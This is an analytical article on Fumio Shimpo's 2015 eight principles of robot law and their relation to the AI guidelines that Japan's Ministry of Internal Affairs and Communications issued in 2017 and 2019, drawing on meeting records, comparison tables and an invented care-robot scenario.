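# Fumio Shimpo and Japan's AI Network Society Guidelines

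## Shimpo's eight principles of robot law and the ministry's interest in AI

Fumio Shimpo, a Japanese legal scholar and professor at Keio University, proposed eight principles for a future law of robots in October 2015. Three months later, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications policy, began convening experts, including Shimpo, on the social effects of AI. The ministry's main advisory body on the subject since October 2016 has been the Conference toward AI Network Society (the Conference). The Conference produced the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions of 28 July 2017 (the 2017 draft guidelines), which explain nine principles for developers. It also produced the AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 (the 2019 guidelines), for people who use AI or provide AI services. How much these texts owe to Shimpo's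 eight principles depends first on what those principles were and what the ministry wanted from AI policy.

Shimpo came to robots from privacy law. Shimpo's entry in KAKEN, the database of Japan's public research grants (*新保 史生*), lists posts at the University of Tsukuba from 2005 and at Keio from 2009, and grants for research on biometric identification, privacy impact assessments for government computer systems, and the right to privacy in a networked society. In 2014 Shimpo and two co-authors published a book on thirty years of the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Shimpo also served as vice-chair of the OECD's working party on security and privacy, according to the speaker's profile in Shimpo (2017), *ロボットと人工知能の普及と法的課題* ("The spread of robots and AI, and the legal issues"), the printed version of a November 2016 lecture.

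### The New Eight Principles

On 11 October 2015, Shimpo gave a talk called "Why 'robot law'?" at a meeting to prepare the founding of a Japanese Robot Law Society. He presented the "New Eight Principles of Laws of Robotics" (the New Eight Principles), which the slides labelled a tentative proposal. Shimpo (2020) wrote in *ＡＩ原則は機能するか？* ("Do AI principles work?") that he modelled them on the eight principles in the OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines, which set out how governments and companies should treat personal data.

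The other point of reference was the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reprints them. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break the First or Second. Shimpo told the 2016 audience that these laws are a philosophy, not law or a norm, and that society would need something that has the effect of law or a norm.

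Set beside the OECD list, the New Eight Principles show both ancestors.

| | New Eight Principles (2015) | OECD principle in the same place (1980) | Counterpart in Asimov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans first (人間第一) | Collection limitation | First Law |
| 2 | Obedience to orders (命令服従) | Data quality | Second Law |
| 3 | Confidentiality (秘密保持) | Purpose specification | None |
| 4 | Use limitation (利用制限) | Use limitation | None |
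| 5 | Security safeguards (安全保護) | Security safeguards | None |
| 6 | Openness and transparency (公開・透明性) | Openness | None |
| 7 | Individual participation (個人参加) | Individual participation | None |
| 8 | Accountability (責任) | Accountability | None |

The last five principles carry the usual Japanese names of the OECD's last five, in the same order, with "transparency" as the only addition. Shimpo dropped the OECD's first three, which require an organisation to collect personal data sparingly and fairly, keep it accurate, and state at the outset what it is for. Two principles that echo Asimov and one about secrets replaced them, perhaps because a robot can injure someone about whom it holds no data.

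In the printed lecture, Shimpo names the principles but doesn't explain them. Their content probably comes from the OECD texts behind five of them and from the problems Shimpo was describing in the same years.

"Humans first" corresponds to Asimov's First Law and "obedience to orders" to the Second. No principle corresponds to the Third Law, on the robot's own survival. Shimpo (2018), in *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law*, called AI and robots at their current stage "nothing more than tools which only operate according to human intentions", and warned of AI running out of control as machines gained autonomy. Obedience would then mean that AI and robots remain tools. Taken literally, the principle places the duty to obey on the machine, but a court needs a person or a company to hold to that duty. In the 2016 lecture, however, Shimpo suggested that the law might one day recognise an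 "AI person", much as it recognises companies, with duties such as paying tax.

The third principle is confidentiality. Neither source has a principle by that name, though it is close to a privacy lawyer's concerns. Shimpo (2018), in *AI、ロボット、IoT及びビッグデータの活用における消費者保護をめぐる諸課題について*, a set of slides on consumer protection, pointed out that a robot's cameras, microphones and sensors constantly record their surroundings. A household robot therefore collects a lot of information that people in the home would not tell a stranger. The principle is most naturally read as requiring whoever makes or runs the robot to keep that information from getting out.

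The OECD's use limitation principle bars an organisation from using personal data for a new purpose unless the person consents or the law allows it. The parallel worry for robots is what Shimpo called "function creep", where a function designed for one purpose ends up serving another that nobody planned. The slides also give cruder cases of misuse, in which someone uses a drone to watch people undressing or flies a small one through a gap in a window to steal a company's secrets. A limit on use would bind the drone's owner at least as much as its maker.

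In the OECD text, security safeguards protect data against loss, unauthorised access and tampering. With a robot, the damage can be physical. Shimpo said in 2016 that a computer virus feels like somebody else's problem, but that malware in a household robot or a self-driving car could cause an accident. Shimpo also noted that Japan's statute against unauthorised access covers break-ins over a network but not a person who reprograms a robot in person. The principle's Japanese name can mean safety as well as security, and MIC later used the same name for a principle about danger to people's lives and bodies.

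The OECD's openness principle asks organisations to be open about what data they hold and what they do with it. Shimpo's slides don't explain what transparency adds to this for robots, but one proposal in them gives a fair idea. Shimpo suggested that the law might in future require sellers who use advanced AI profiling to make sure customers know, before ordering, that they are dealing with an AI. If a seller failed to do this, an order that the AI had persuaded the customer to place would be void.

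The principle of individual participation, borrowed from data protection, is harder to apply to robots. In data protection, it lets people ask what information an organisation holds on them, see it, and have mistakes corrected. Someone filmed in the street by a delivery robot could make the same request, but it is much less clear what participation would mean for someone the robot has knocked down.

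Accountability makes the organisation that controls the data responsible for its own compliance. The Japanese word, *sekinin*, also covers legal liability, the problem Shimpo kept returning to. Shimpo argued that negligence depends on whether someone could have foreseen the outcome, so it is difficult to blame a developer for a judgement that an AI reached beyond human control. Product liability covers defective robots but, Shimpo said in the lecture, not information as such, so it may not cover a mistake in an AI's own reasoning.

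### RoboLaw and the industry's objection

Shimpo traces the first hint to RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project on the law and ethics of robotics that published its guidelines in September 2014. He described them as the first attempt to treat the legal problems of robots systematically, but added that the project had not managed to produce a systematic set of guidelines and had to start from particular problems instead. The research cost €1.49 million, which Shimpo contrasted with the much smaller budgets of commissioned studies in Japan. Shimpo (2019), *ＡＩ原則は機能するか？*, the slides behind the 2020 article, lists RoboLaw as the earliest entry in its table of public-sector principles. Britain's engineering research council had published five principles of robotics earlier, in 2010, and Shimpo credits these as the first of the recent wave.

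This recollection dates from five years later, but nothing in the earlier record contradicts it. It also fits the result, since RoboLaw had started from individual cases and found no general scheme, whereas Shimpo started with a general scheme that lawyers in many countries already knew. The 2016 lecture called this approach "Robot Law by Design", which meant working out the principles before robots are everywhere instead of adding them afterwards. The phrase recalls "privacy by design", the idea that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start. KAKEN lists Shimpo as a contributor to a 2012 Japanese book on that idea.

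Shimpo recounts that opponents of the proposal feared it meant tighter regulation and would discourage the development of technology. On 18 January 2016 the industrial newspaper *Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun* ran a headline about objections from people in the industry and asked whether the founding of the society had run into trouble. In July 2018 Shimpo wrote that the Robot Law Society still did not exist. A smaller Robot Law Study Group, inside an existing association for information network law, started work on 21 May 2016 with Shimpo as its head. Later that year Shimpo also became principal investigator of a project on AI, robots and social systems, which ran from November 2016 to March 2020 according to JST's *Trans-disciplinary Research Project on Co-designing Social Systems*.

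Shimpo replied that the critics had mistaken the purpose of the principles, which were meant to give people a common understanding from which they could later discuss rules and any necessary regulation. In the 2018 slides, Shimpo stated more bluntly that passing a statute called a "robot law" was not the aim. Shimpo also wrote there that research in Japan was already suffering a chilling effect although no regulation of it existed, and linked this to Japanese legal culture and attitudes to compliance. If that is right, developers hold back because they are unsure of their legal position, and shared principles might make them bolder. Neither Shimpo nor the critics, as Shimpo reports them, offered figures for the effect.

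The industry's reading had some basis. Shimpo had asked for something that would have effect as a law or norm, and by 2020 he was proposing a basic law on emerging technologies that would put principles into statute.

Much of this quarrel is about soft law: published rules or guidance that carry no legal penalty. A company that ignores soft law faces no fine, though it may lose customers or public contracts, and a legislature may later turn the guidance into a statute. The OECD privacy principles are a textbook case. The 1980 guidelines bound nobody. In Shimpo's summary they asked four things of member states:

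- to take the principles into account in their own law
- not to obstruct the flow of personal data between countries without good reason under the banner of privacy
- to cooperate in carrying the guidelines out
- to agree promptly on procedures for applying them

Many OECD members had no privacy statute at the time. By 2020 every member had legislation on personal data, and countries outside the OECD had written the eight principles into their own laws. The OECD left the eight principles unchanged when it revised the guidelines in 2013.

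Shimpo took this history as evidence that principles can spread widely without penalties. A robot maker could instead conclude that voluntary principles can become binding law, as those of 1980 did nearly everywhere.

### Why a telecommunications ministry took up AI

MIC is responsible for local government, elections, the postal service and telecommunications, so it had no obvious claim to robots. The industry ministry had long run Japan's robot policy, and the transport ministry set the safety standards for cars. But no ministry had yet taken charge of AI in 2016, and several parts of the government took it up at the same time. Shimpo told the audience that November that the education ministry had started a research programme and the Cabinet Office had set up a panel on AI and society. MIC became involved through its responsibility for telecommunications networks.

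The ministry's term was "AI networking". *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究*, the outline of a research project on AI networks, defines it as AI systems connecting to the internet or other networks and beginning to work with one another and with other kinds of system. A clear example would be a care robot that sends speech to a distant server, reads a patient's monitor and unlocks the front door for a nurse. A robot arm that runs alone in a factory would fall outside the definition.

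That outline divides the risks into failures of the network to do what people expect and infringements of people's rights. It calls for governance that protects users and stops harm from spreading to third parties and society, and it lists fair competition between AI service providers as one of the preconditions for that governance. Most of this is familiar work for a telecommunications regulator, which already deals with network reliability, fair competition and subscriber protection.

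MIC's first expert group on the subject met from January to June 2016 and published its report, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016) ("The effects and risks of AI networking"), on 20 June. The group looked at industry, jobs and measures of well-being, and used robots as the example in its risk scenarios. By then the ministry and Shimpo were studying much the same thing, networked machines that act on their own. The group hoped for a "Wisdom Network Society", or WINS, in which people live alongside AI networks and knowledge circulates freely and safely. A year later, the Conference's *報告書2017* (2017) listed human dignity, individual autonomy, controllability and transparency among the basic ideas of that society.

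MIC also had international ambitions. In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7 information and communications ministers in Takamatsu. MIC's minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion of AI, including principles for its development, with help from bodies such as the OECD. The expert group reported that the other countries agreed. Non-binding principles suited this purpose better than a statute, which would have applied only in Japan, because other governments could use them as a draft. The title of the 2017 draft guidelines includes the words "for International Discussions", and Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) included the guidelines in a worldwide survey of AI ethics guidelines.

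In *ＡＩの研究開発の原則の策定* ("Drawing up principles for AI research and development"), MIC proposed drafting the principles with reference to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and on security. Shimpo had used the privacy guidelines in 2015.

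## What the official records show about Shimpo's role

Shimpo took part in the discussions behind the 2017 draft guidelines and cited the New Eight Principles in them. In late 2016, MIC officials recorded several suggestions under his name, and a few of these reappear in what the officials proposed next. There is much less evidence of his role in the 2019 guidelines. He still sat on the Conference, but not on the committee that MIC assigned to compile them.

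| Date | Event | Shimpo's known part |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2016 | MIC's study group on AI networking meets | On the draft member list |
| 29–30 April 2016 | G7 ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) meet at Takamatsu | None |
| 31 October 2016 | The Conference meets for the first time | No known remark |
| 8 November 2016 | The R&D Principles Committee, the Conference's committee on principles for developers, meets for the first time | Present and spoke |
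| 31 January 2017 | Public consultation on the planned guidelines closes | Named in the consultation paper |
| 28 July 2017 | The Conference releases the 2017 draft guidelines | Member of the Conference and the R&D Principles Committee |
| July 2018 | The Conference publishes draft principles for the use of AI | Unclear |
| August 2019 | The Conference publishes the 2019 guidelines | Member of the Conference only |

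### The study group and the Takamatsu meeting

Shimpo was involved before the Conference existed. In early 2016 MIC's research arm, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, set up a study group on "ICT intelligence", its term for computers and networks that grow more intelligent and work more closely with people. The group's draft charter lists 36 people, including Shimpo as an ordinary member and Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo as chair. At least seven of the others were practising lawyers or taught in law faculties.

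This was almost certainly the group that published its final report in June under the heading of AI networking. The same institute ran both, and the overview of the 15 April interim report presents AI networking as the central change within ICT intelligence. The ministry's charters date the start to February 2016, while some accounts give January.

The interim report listed eight principles for AI development, including human control of AI networks and respect for dignity and privacy. Two weeks later Takaichi took the list to Takamatsu and, according to the Conference's draft charter, gave it to the other G7 ministers as a starting point for the discussion she was proposing. The ministers agreed to the discussion but did not adopt the principles. Takaichi told reporters after the first day that her call for further discussion had general support, according to The Japan Times' *Japan pushes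 basic AI rules at G-7 tech meeting* (2016). Both accounts of the other ministers' reaction come from the Japanese side.

Shimpo's list also had eight principles, but that is weak evidence that he influenced the ministry's list. He was one of 36 members, and not the only one working on robot law. Another member, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, published an article in 2016 on both robot law and the ministry's eight principles.

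### Shimpo's seats in 2017

MIC then reorganised the study group into the Conference. The member lists of July 2017 contain 34 names for the Conference, including its chair and vice-chair, and 38 for the R&D Principles Committee. Shimpo is on both lists, as are fourteen other people, so serving on both bodies was fairly common.

Shimpo held no office in the Conference or the R&D Principles Committee. Sudo chaired the Conference, and Shimpo was not among the ten members with the title of *kanji*, roughly an organising member. Hirano chaired the R&D Principles Committee, with a deputy and a technical adviser, the engineering professor Koichi Hori. Shimpo was also not on the Conference's committee to assess the impact of AI.

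A member list shows whom the ministry had asked to take part, but it is weak evidence of who attended. The minutes of the R&D Principles Committee's first meeting record that three company executives sent substitutes. The list is even weaker evidence of authorship, because a secretariat of officials from the ministry's institute prepared the papers and proposed options, and the members commented on them.

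Membership in the Conference also does not show that a person agreed with the draft guidelines. At the second meeting, on 15 December 2016, the academic Toshiya Jitsuzumi argued that the guidelines should not constrain developers. Katsunori Tanizaki, a bank executive, objected that users would then bear the responsibility developers had escaped. Both men were still members when the draft came out, and it is unlikely to have fully satisfied both.

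The minutes show that Shimpo himself attended the first committee meeting, where thirty members were present or had sent a substitute. Hirano and four others gave presentations, but Shimpo did not.

### What Shimpo told the committee

Much better evidence comes from the issues paper that the secretariat completed on 28 December 2016. The officials sorted members' comments by topic, named the member who made each one, and added their own proposals after them. Shimpo's comments, all from the first two meetings of the R&D Principles Committee, appear on nine of the 64 slides, about as many as Hirano's or Hori's.

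In one comment, Shimpo referred directly to the New Eight Principles. During the first meeting's discussion of accountability, he said that the "Shimpo Eight Principles of Robot Law" had included a principle of responsibility, which meant legal as well as ethical or moral responsibility. He added that meeting it would require literacy as well as accountability. The committee and the ministry's officials therefore knew about the principles by November 2016, nearly nine months before the draft guidelines appeared.

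The officials agreed only partly with him on this point. They proposed that developers explain the benefits and risks of their systems to users and society, and that the guidelines give some direction on how developers and users should divide responsibility. Their proposals on accountability did not include literacy.

Shimpo's influence is clearest on profiling, the use of data to infer what a person is like or will do. At the second meeting, he argued that AI profiling threatens people's ability to make their own decisions as well as their control over personal data, and that developers should pay it particular attention. The study group's June 2016 report had not mentioned profiling under its privacy principle, and no other member raised it in the comments the officials collected. The officials then proposed special care in the design of profiling AI, reasoning much as Shimpo had that it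 can violate the personal autonomy on which the right to privacy rests.

The officials' new wording also matches Shimpo's comments on a smaller point about security. Shimpo said that an AI system's physical resistance to accidents and attacks mattered too. The 2016 report had already called for resistance to physical attacks, and the officials added accidents.

The officials also cited a 2016 article by Shimpo, whose title translates as "The dawn of robot law", when they listed function creep among the risks that developers should test for. The 17 works in the paper's bibliography include this article, Hirano's article on robot law, Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a White House report on AI.

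Shimpo's other suggestions had mixed results, and in most cases someone else had made the same point.

| Shimpo's suggestion | The officials' proposal | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Combine common guidelines with separate ones for each field | The same combination | Three other members preferred it too |
| Put "by design" measures at the front of the guidelines | Design-stage measures for security, safety and privacy | The study group's 2016 report had all three |
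| Include "humanity first" | Humanity as the central value of the ethics principle | Another member asked for this at the next meeting |
| Treat the order of the principles as a message | A new order that starts with a principle on linking AI systems and puts ethics seventh | Two others called the order important, and Hori had asked for a review of it |
| Affirm the free flow of information, freedom of expression and open data | Partly in the guidelines' basic ideas, partly left for later guidance on use | None in the paper |
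| Consider limits on use | A second set of guidelines, for the use of AI | Hirano and another member had raised use at the Conference a week earlier |
| Collect annual reports on compliance from each country | Exchange of information and good practice, with no annual report | None in the paper |

The "by design" row is hard to interpret because Shimpo had been on the study group whose report already contained the idea. He may have been repeating a view that everyone shared or one he had introduced himself some months before, and the paper doesn't show which.

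"Humanity first" is close to the first of the New Eight Principles, "humans first". Shimpo told the committee that "humans first" meant AI must not surpass human worth or existence, and must not become human. This is compatible with the "AI person" in his lecture the same month, as long as that person would resemble a company rather than a human being. The officials adopted the emphasis on humanity but not the point that AI must not become human.

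The proposal for annual reports would probably have changed the guidelines most. Shimpo presented it as an indirect way to make them effective. The body that issued the guidelines would ask each country's authorities how far developers were complying and publish the answers in comparable form, so that countries could see who was lagging behind. The officials kept the exchange of information but dropped the regular reporting.

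### The consultation and the 2017 draft

The public had until 31 January 2017 to comment on the issues paper. The officials wanted views on much more than the wording of the principles. They suggested adding a ninth principle, on cooperation between AI systems, to the eight from Takamatsu. They also proposed leaving out research in closed laboratories not connected to an outside network, to protect academic freedom.

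They also suggested ways to give the non-binding principles practical effect. Governments could take the principles into account when they bought AI or funded research on it. An independent body could certify AI systems whose developers volunteered for assessment, and users of a certified system might then face less legal liability if it harmed someone. The service provider or developer would take on a corresponding share of the liability, so that the victim would still have someone to sue.

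The secretariat reported on the consultation on 23 January, eight days before the consultation closed, so its report contains no responses. Those responses would show whether the companies that had objected to Shimpo's own proposal a year earlier raised the same fears about the ministry's. They would also help separate the effect of outside criticism from that of members' comments. No remarks under Shimpo's name are known from the seven months between the issues paper and the draft.

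The ministry credited the draft, released on 28 July, to the Conference as a whole. MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) describes the Conference as a body of "advisory experts" and does not single out any member.

### The 2019 guidelines and afterwards

Guidance on the use of AI went through different committees. MIC's *報告書2018（案）* (2018) ("Report 2018, draft") included the draft principles for this guidance and went before a joint meeting of the impact assessment committee and a committee on "environment development" (環境整備). Shimpo was not on the impact assessment committee in 2017, and the 2017 lists do not include the environment development committee, so it is unclear whether he worked on the 2018 draft.

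The AI Governance Review Committee began work in November 2018. Its charter was to examine the draft principles and compile guidance on the use of AI. Shimpo is not among the 24 members listed in the draft 2019 report, which again has Hirano as chair. Seventeen of the 24 had served on the R&D Principles Committee in 2017, so the ministry kept much of that group without him. No reason for his absence is on record, and he may simply have been too busy.

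Shimpo could still have had some influence. He remained one of the Conference's 43 members and could comment on the guidelines there. The AI Governance Review Committee's chair could invite outsiders to speak, and the colleagues who moved to the committee had heard Shimpo's arguments in 2016. But no 2019 record is comparable to the issues paper, which shows his name next to a suggestion and the officials' proposal underneath.

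Shimpo kept his Conference seat long after the guidelines came out. In June 2023 he attended an online joint meeting of the Conference and the AI Governance Review Committee, where officials discussed merging MIC's AI guidelines with those of the industry ministry. MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023), the minutes, contains no remark attributed to him, but it covers only the main exchanges. The Conference's roster of 7 March 2025 still lists Shimpo as an ordinary member; Hirano had become vice-chair by then. Shimpo is not on the AI Governance Review Committee's roster of October 2024. He was also absent when the committee discussed AI agents and robots on 2 December 2025, according to MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回） 議事概要* (2025).

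## The 2017 and 2019 guidelines compared with Shimpo's principles

MIC's guidelines resemble Shimpo's New Eight Principles most closely on security and, by 2019, on accountability and transparency. They have no equivalent of his principle of individual participation. The ministry changed its list twice between 2016 and 2019, and several of the later changes brought it closer to Shimpo's.

### The ministry's three lists

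The first list was the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, a one-page handout for the G7 ministers at Takamatsu. Its eight principles were for people who research and develop AI that will connect to networks. The 2017 draft guidelines have nine principles, also for developers. *Towards AI Network Society*, by a ministry official, Tsuchiya (2018), summarises them for an international audience. The 2019 guidelines are for users and have ten principles, listed in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *報告書 2019（案）* (2019) ("Report 2019, draft"). The numbers below show each principle's place in the three lists.

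| Principle | What it asks for | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | Addressed in 2019 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together | – | 1 | 3 | AI service providers, business users, data providers |
| Transparency | Ability to check what a system does and explain its judgements | 1 | 2 | 9 | AI service providers, business users |
| Controllability | Ability to keep a system under control | 3 | 3 | – | – |
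| Safety | No harm to users or third parties | 5 | 4 | 4 | All users |
| Security | Robust and dependable systems | 4 | 5 | 5 | All users, data providers |
| Privacy | No violation of anyone's privacy | 6 | 6 | 6 | All users, data providers |
| Ethics (in 2019, dignity and autonomy) | Respect for human dignity and individual autonomy | 7 | 7 | 7 | All users |
| User assistance | Help for users and opportunities to choose | 2 | 8 | – | – |
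| Accountability | Answering to users and others with a stake | 8 | 9 | 10 | AI service providers, business users |
| Proper use | Use within a proper range and by proper methods | – | – | 1 | All users |
| Proper learning | Attention to the quality of the data that AI learns from | – | – | 2 | All users, data providers |
| Fairness | Attention to bias, and no unjust discrimination | – | – | 8 | AI service providers, business users, data providers |

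The main addition between 2016 and 2017 was collaboration, which became the first principle. In the issues paper of December 2016, the officials had compared this order with one that began with transparency. The argument against putting collaboration first was that connecting systems is not a problem specific to AI. The argument for it was that people who cite a list tend to name its first two or three items, so they would mention a benefit of AI as well as its risks.

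The wording also became milder. The Takamatsu handout referred to "ensuring" controllability and security, whereas in Tsuchiya's summary of the 2017 draft, developers should "pay attention to" them. This fits one of the draft's basic philosophies, avoiding an excessive burden on developers. The exception is the principle on dignity and autonomy, which uses the plain verb "respect" in both 2017 and 2019.

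The transparency principle became narrower as well as milder. In 2016 it covered the behaviour of the whole system, but in 2017 it covered the system's inputs and outputs and the explanation of its judgements. Maruyama, a member of the R&D Principles Committee, had argued for "reasonable transparency" because a high standard could hold back AI whose reasoning is a black box. The safety principle became broader, covering property as well as life and body.

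The 2019 guidelines changed more because they were written for a different audience. AI can keep learning after it leaves the developer, so the people who use it and feed it data also affect how it behaves. The Conference divided users into three groups. AI service providers supply AI services to others as a business, business users use AI in their own work, and consumer users are all other users. Data providers, who supply data for others' AI to learn from, are a separate category.

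Controllability and user assistance were no longer separate principles, though the proper use principle includes a point about involving human judgement. Fairness was a new principle, but it had come up in 2016, when a committee member named Kawashima emailed the secretariat to ask for it and the officials proposed measures against discrimination under the ethics principle.

### Matches and gaps

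The next table compares duties, not wording. "Close" means MIC's principles cover the main duty in Shimpo's principle. "Partial" means they cover some of it or pursue a similar end in another way. The table's account of Shimpo's principles relies on the OECD texts he used as a model and on his other remarks about robots.

| New Eight Principles | Takamatsu, 2016 | 2017 draft guidelines | 2019 guidelines |
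|---|---|---|---|
| Humans first | Partial (ethics, safety) | Partial (ethics, safety) | Partial (dignity and autonomy, safety) |
| Obedience to orders | Partial (controllability) | Partial (controllability) | None |
| Confidentiality | Partial (privacy, security) | Partial (privacy, security) | Partial (privacy, security) |
| Use limitation | None | None | Partial (proper use) |
| Security safeguards | Close (security, safety) | Close (security, safety) | Close (security, safety) |
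| Openness and transparency | Partial (transparency) | Partial (transparency) | Close (transparency, accountability) |
| Individual participation | None | None | None |
| Accountability | Partial (accountability) | Partial (accountability) | Close (accountability) |

The guidelines match Shimpo's principles most clearly on security. Shimpo worried about hackers who could make a robot injure someone, and MIC covered the same danger in two principles, one on the system's resistance to attack and one on harm to people.

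Shimpo's list has no single principle for privacy. He spread it over several, such as confidentiality, use limitation and individual participation. MIC put privacy into one principle and proposed that it cover undisturbed private life, personal data, the secrecy of communications and information about the body. This is broader than data protection, since it would cover a robot that enters a bedroom without recording anything, but it is less specific about what the person affected can demand.

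The two lists at first used "transparency" for different things. The OECD's openness principle is about an organisation's practices, while MIC's principle in 2016 and 2017 was about the machine. A company could publish a full account of the data its robots collect and still be unable to explain why one of them dropped a patient. The 2019 guidelines cover both. Under their accountability principle, AI service providers and business users should announce their policy on using AI if its judgements directly affect consumers or third parties, unless a human actually makes the final decision. The transparency principle doesn't call for anyone to disclose algorithms, source code or training data.

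The meaning of accountability also moved closer to Shimpo's. His principle included legal responsibility, whereas MIC's version for developers was mostly about explaining their systems and listening to the people concerned. A note in the 2019 draft report defines accountability as giving the people affected a proper explanation and, where necessary, paying compensation. But the guidelines are soft law, so a victim would still need ordinary liability law to force a company to pay.

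Obedience to orders differs from controllability. A robot with a working off switch is controllable even if it ignores a nurse's orders, and an obedient robot can be dangerous if it follows a burglar's instructions. The Takamatsu handout at least specified control "by humans". By December the officials were proposing supervision by humans or by other trustworthy AI, which could mean one machine taking orders from another.

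Neither list for developers limits use, perhaps because a developer has little power over a product once someone else owns it. The officials wrote a second set of guidelines partly because a user might put a system to a purpose the developer had expressly ruled out. The 2019 principle of proper use addresses this risk, though "proper" leaves much more to the user's judgement than the OECD's rule does.

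Shimpo's principle of individual participation is the main one missing from the guidelines. The similar-sounding principle of user assistance helps the person operating the AI, through sensible default settings, clear options and emergency warnings, but someone whom the AI has recorded may not be operating it. Perhaps the officials thought existing privacy rules covered this, since they proposed that the privacy principle refer to the OECD's guidelines.

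Four of MIC's principles have no counterpart in Shimpo's list: collaboration, user assistance, proper learning and fairness. Collaboration reflects the ministry's responsibility for networks. Proper learning resembles the OECD's data quality principle, which Shimpo had dropped, but proper learning is mainly about how well and how securely the AI works. Although Shimpo did not make fairness one of his eight principles in 2015, he warned in his 2018 slides that an algorithm may discriminate without anyone intending it to, and asked whether RoboCop would be free of racial bias.

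### Illustration: a care robot shares a conversation

This invented case shows how the lists differ in practice. A nursing home buys a networked care robot. The robot records a resident telling her daughter that she can't sleep, and sends the recording to a pharmacy's AI system. The pharmacy then offers the resident sleeping pills. The case is plausible because the Conference toward AI Network Society's *2020 Report (Outline)* (2020) describes smart speakers and butler robots that combine health data with data on daily life.

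Shimpo's principles apply to almost every step. Confidentiality would keep the conversation between the resident and her daughter, or at most within the home. Use limitation would stop the home from using a recording made for the resident's care as a sales lead. Openness would mean telling both women that the robot records and where the recordings go. Under individual participation, either of them could ask to hear the recording and have mistakes corrected. Obedience suggests that the robot should stop recording when the resident tells it to, but it's unclear from the list what the robot should do if the home has ordered it to continue.

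It is less clear who has to do all this. In the OECD's model, the duties fall on whoever controls the data, which here would be the nursing home and then the pharmacy. The robot's maker would be responsible mainly for security and for meeting any duty to build a machine that obeys.

Under the 2017 draft guidelines, nearly everything depends on the robot's maker and the developer of the pharmacy's system. Both should consider privacy, and the officials had proposed that developers assess the effects on privacy in advance and take particular care with AI that profiles people. The transparency principle would help the home find out where the recording went. The user assistance principle might mean giving staff an easy way to switch recording off. The collaboration principle, however, encourages developers to make systems that connect smoothly, and such a connection let the recording reach the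 pharmacy.

The nursing home has no duties under this draft if it only uses the robot, but it could have some if it did part of the engineering itself. In the issues paper, the officials treated "developer" and "user" as relative terms. A business that combined its own AI with another company's and offered the result to the public would be a user in relation to that company and a developer in relation to its customers.

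Under the 2019 guidelines, the nursing home is responsible for much more. As a business user, it should respect the privacy of others, keep its use of the robot within a proper range, and watch for risks that arise from connections between systems. The principle on dignity and autonomy also covers the pharmacy, which should avoid manipulating the resident's decisions and consider how profiling might disadvantage her. Both businesses should be ready to explain what happened and, if necessary, to compensate her. If the home doesn't run the AI itself, it may not be able to do all of this, but it should at least ask the developer or service provider to act.

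Although the resident spends all day with the robot, the 2019 guidelines count her as a third party and not as a user, because the home is using it to care for her. Her daughter is a third party too. Neither has any duties or a stated right to obtain the recording. If the resident had hired the robot herself for use at home, she would be a consumer user and would be expected to consider her daughter's privacy as well as her own.

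### Where the overlap came from

Shimpo was in a position to influence even MIC's first list. The best evidence that he did would be MIC's use of a principle he had added to the OECD's. But MIC's lists only partly match his three additions (humans first, obedience and confidentiality), and other sources could explain the resemblance. On controllability, for example, the officials cited Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and technical papers on safely interrupting an AI.

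There is better evidence that MIC and Shimpo both drew on the OECD than that MIC borrowed from Shimpo. MIC had proposed at Takamatsu to draw on the OECD's guidelines, and the issues paper set out side by side the contents of the OECD guidelines on privacy, security and cryptography. All three include a responsibility principle, so the match on accountability is weak evidence that MIC took the idea from Shimpo.

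But MIC and Shimpo seem to have borrowed mainly from different OECD texts. Three consecutive principles in the OECD's security guidelines deal with risk assessment, security design and implementation, and security management. The ministry's 2016 study group organised its notes on security, controllability, safety and privacy in the same three steps. The security guidelines also have a principle called ethics, which the privacy guidelines lack. Shimpo worked from the privacy guidelines. This would explain why MIC's and Shimpo's lists agree on security and responsibility but not on individual participation, which appears only in the privacy guidelines.

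The third possibility is that anyone writing AI principles in those years would have covered much the same subjects. For a talk in 2019, Shimpo found 97 sets of principles and guidelines from Japan and abroad. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence included privacy, fairness, safety and responsibility to society in its ethical guidelines of February 2017. The European Commission's expert group listed privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability among its seven requirements in April 2019.

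These similarities show that the subjects were common, but most of the 97 texts came after Takamatsu, so MIC can't have copied its first list from those. Some of the influence ran from Japan to other countries. The Conference's 2019 draft report traces the OECD's work on AI principles to the Takamatsu proposal, and two leading members of the Conference, Osamu Sudo and Susumu Hirano, sat on the OECD's expert group. MIC's guidelines and the OECD's 2019 AI principles therefore agree partly because MIC's work influenced the OECD's.

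The OECD's earlier guidelines and the common concerns of the time are probably enough to explain the overlap between the lists as a whole. Shimpo's influence is more plausible on narrower points. Proper use, the first of the 2019 principles, fits his request for limits on use, though he was not the only member who had wanted guidance for users. By 2019 the Conference had also moved profiling from privacy to dignity and autonomy, which fits his worry that profiling threatens people's ability to decide for themselves. Others shared this worry by then. In October 2018 Public Voice, a group set up by an American privacy organisation, called for a ban on secret profiling.

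## Shimpo's own verdict on the guidelines and Japan's later AI law

By early 2020, Shimpo believed that Japan had been a leader in writing AI principles but that voluntary principles now needed legal backing. He argued this in "Do AI principles work?", an article that grew out of a talk on 19 December 2019 and was published in MIC's policy journal. Japan's AI Act of 2025 somewhat resembles the law he proposed, but it has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their principles.

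### A boom in copied principles

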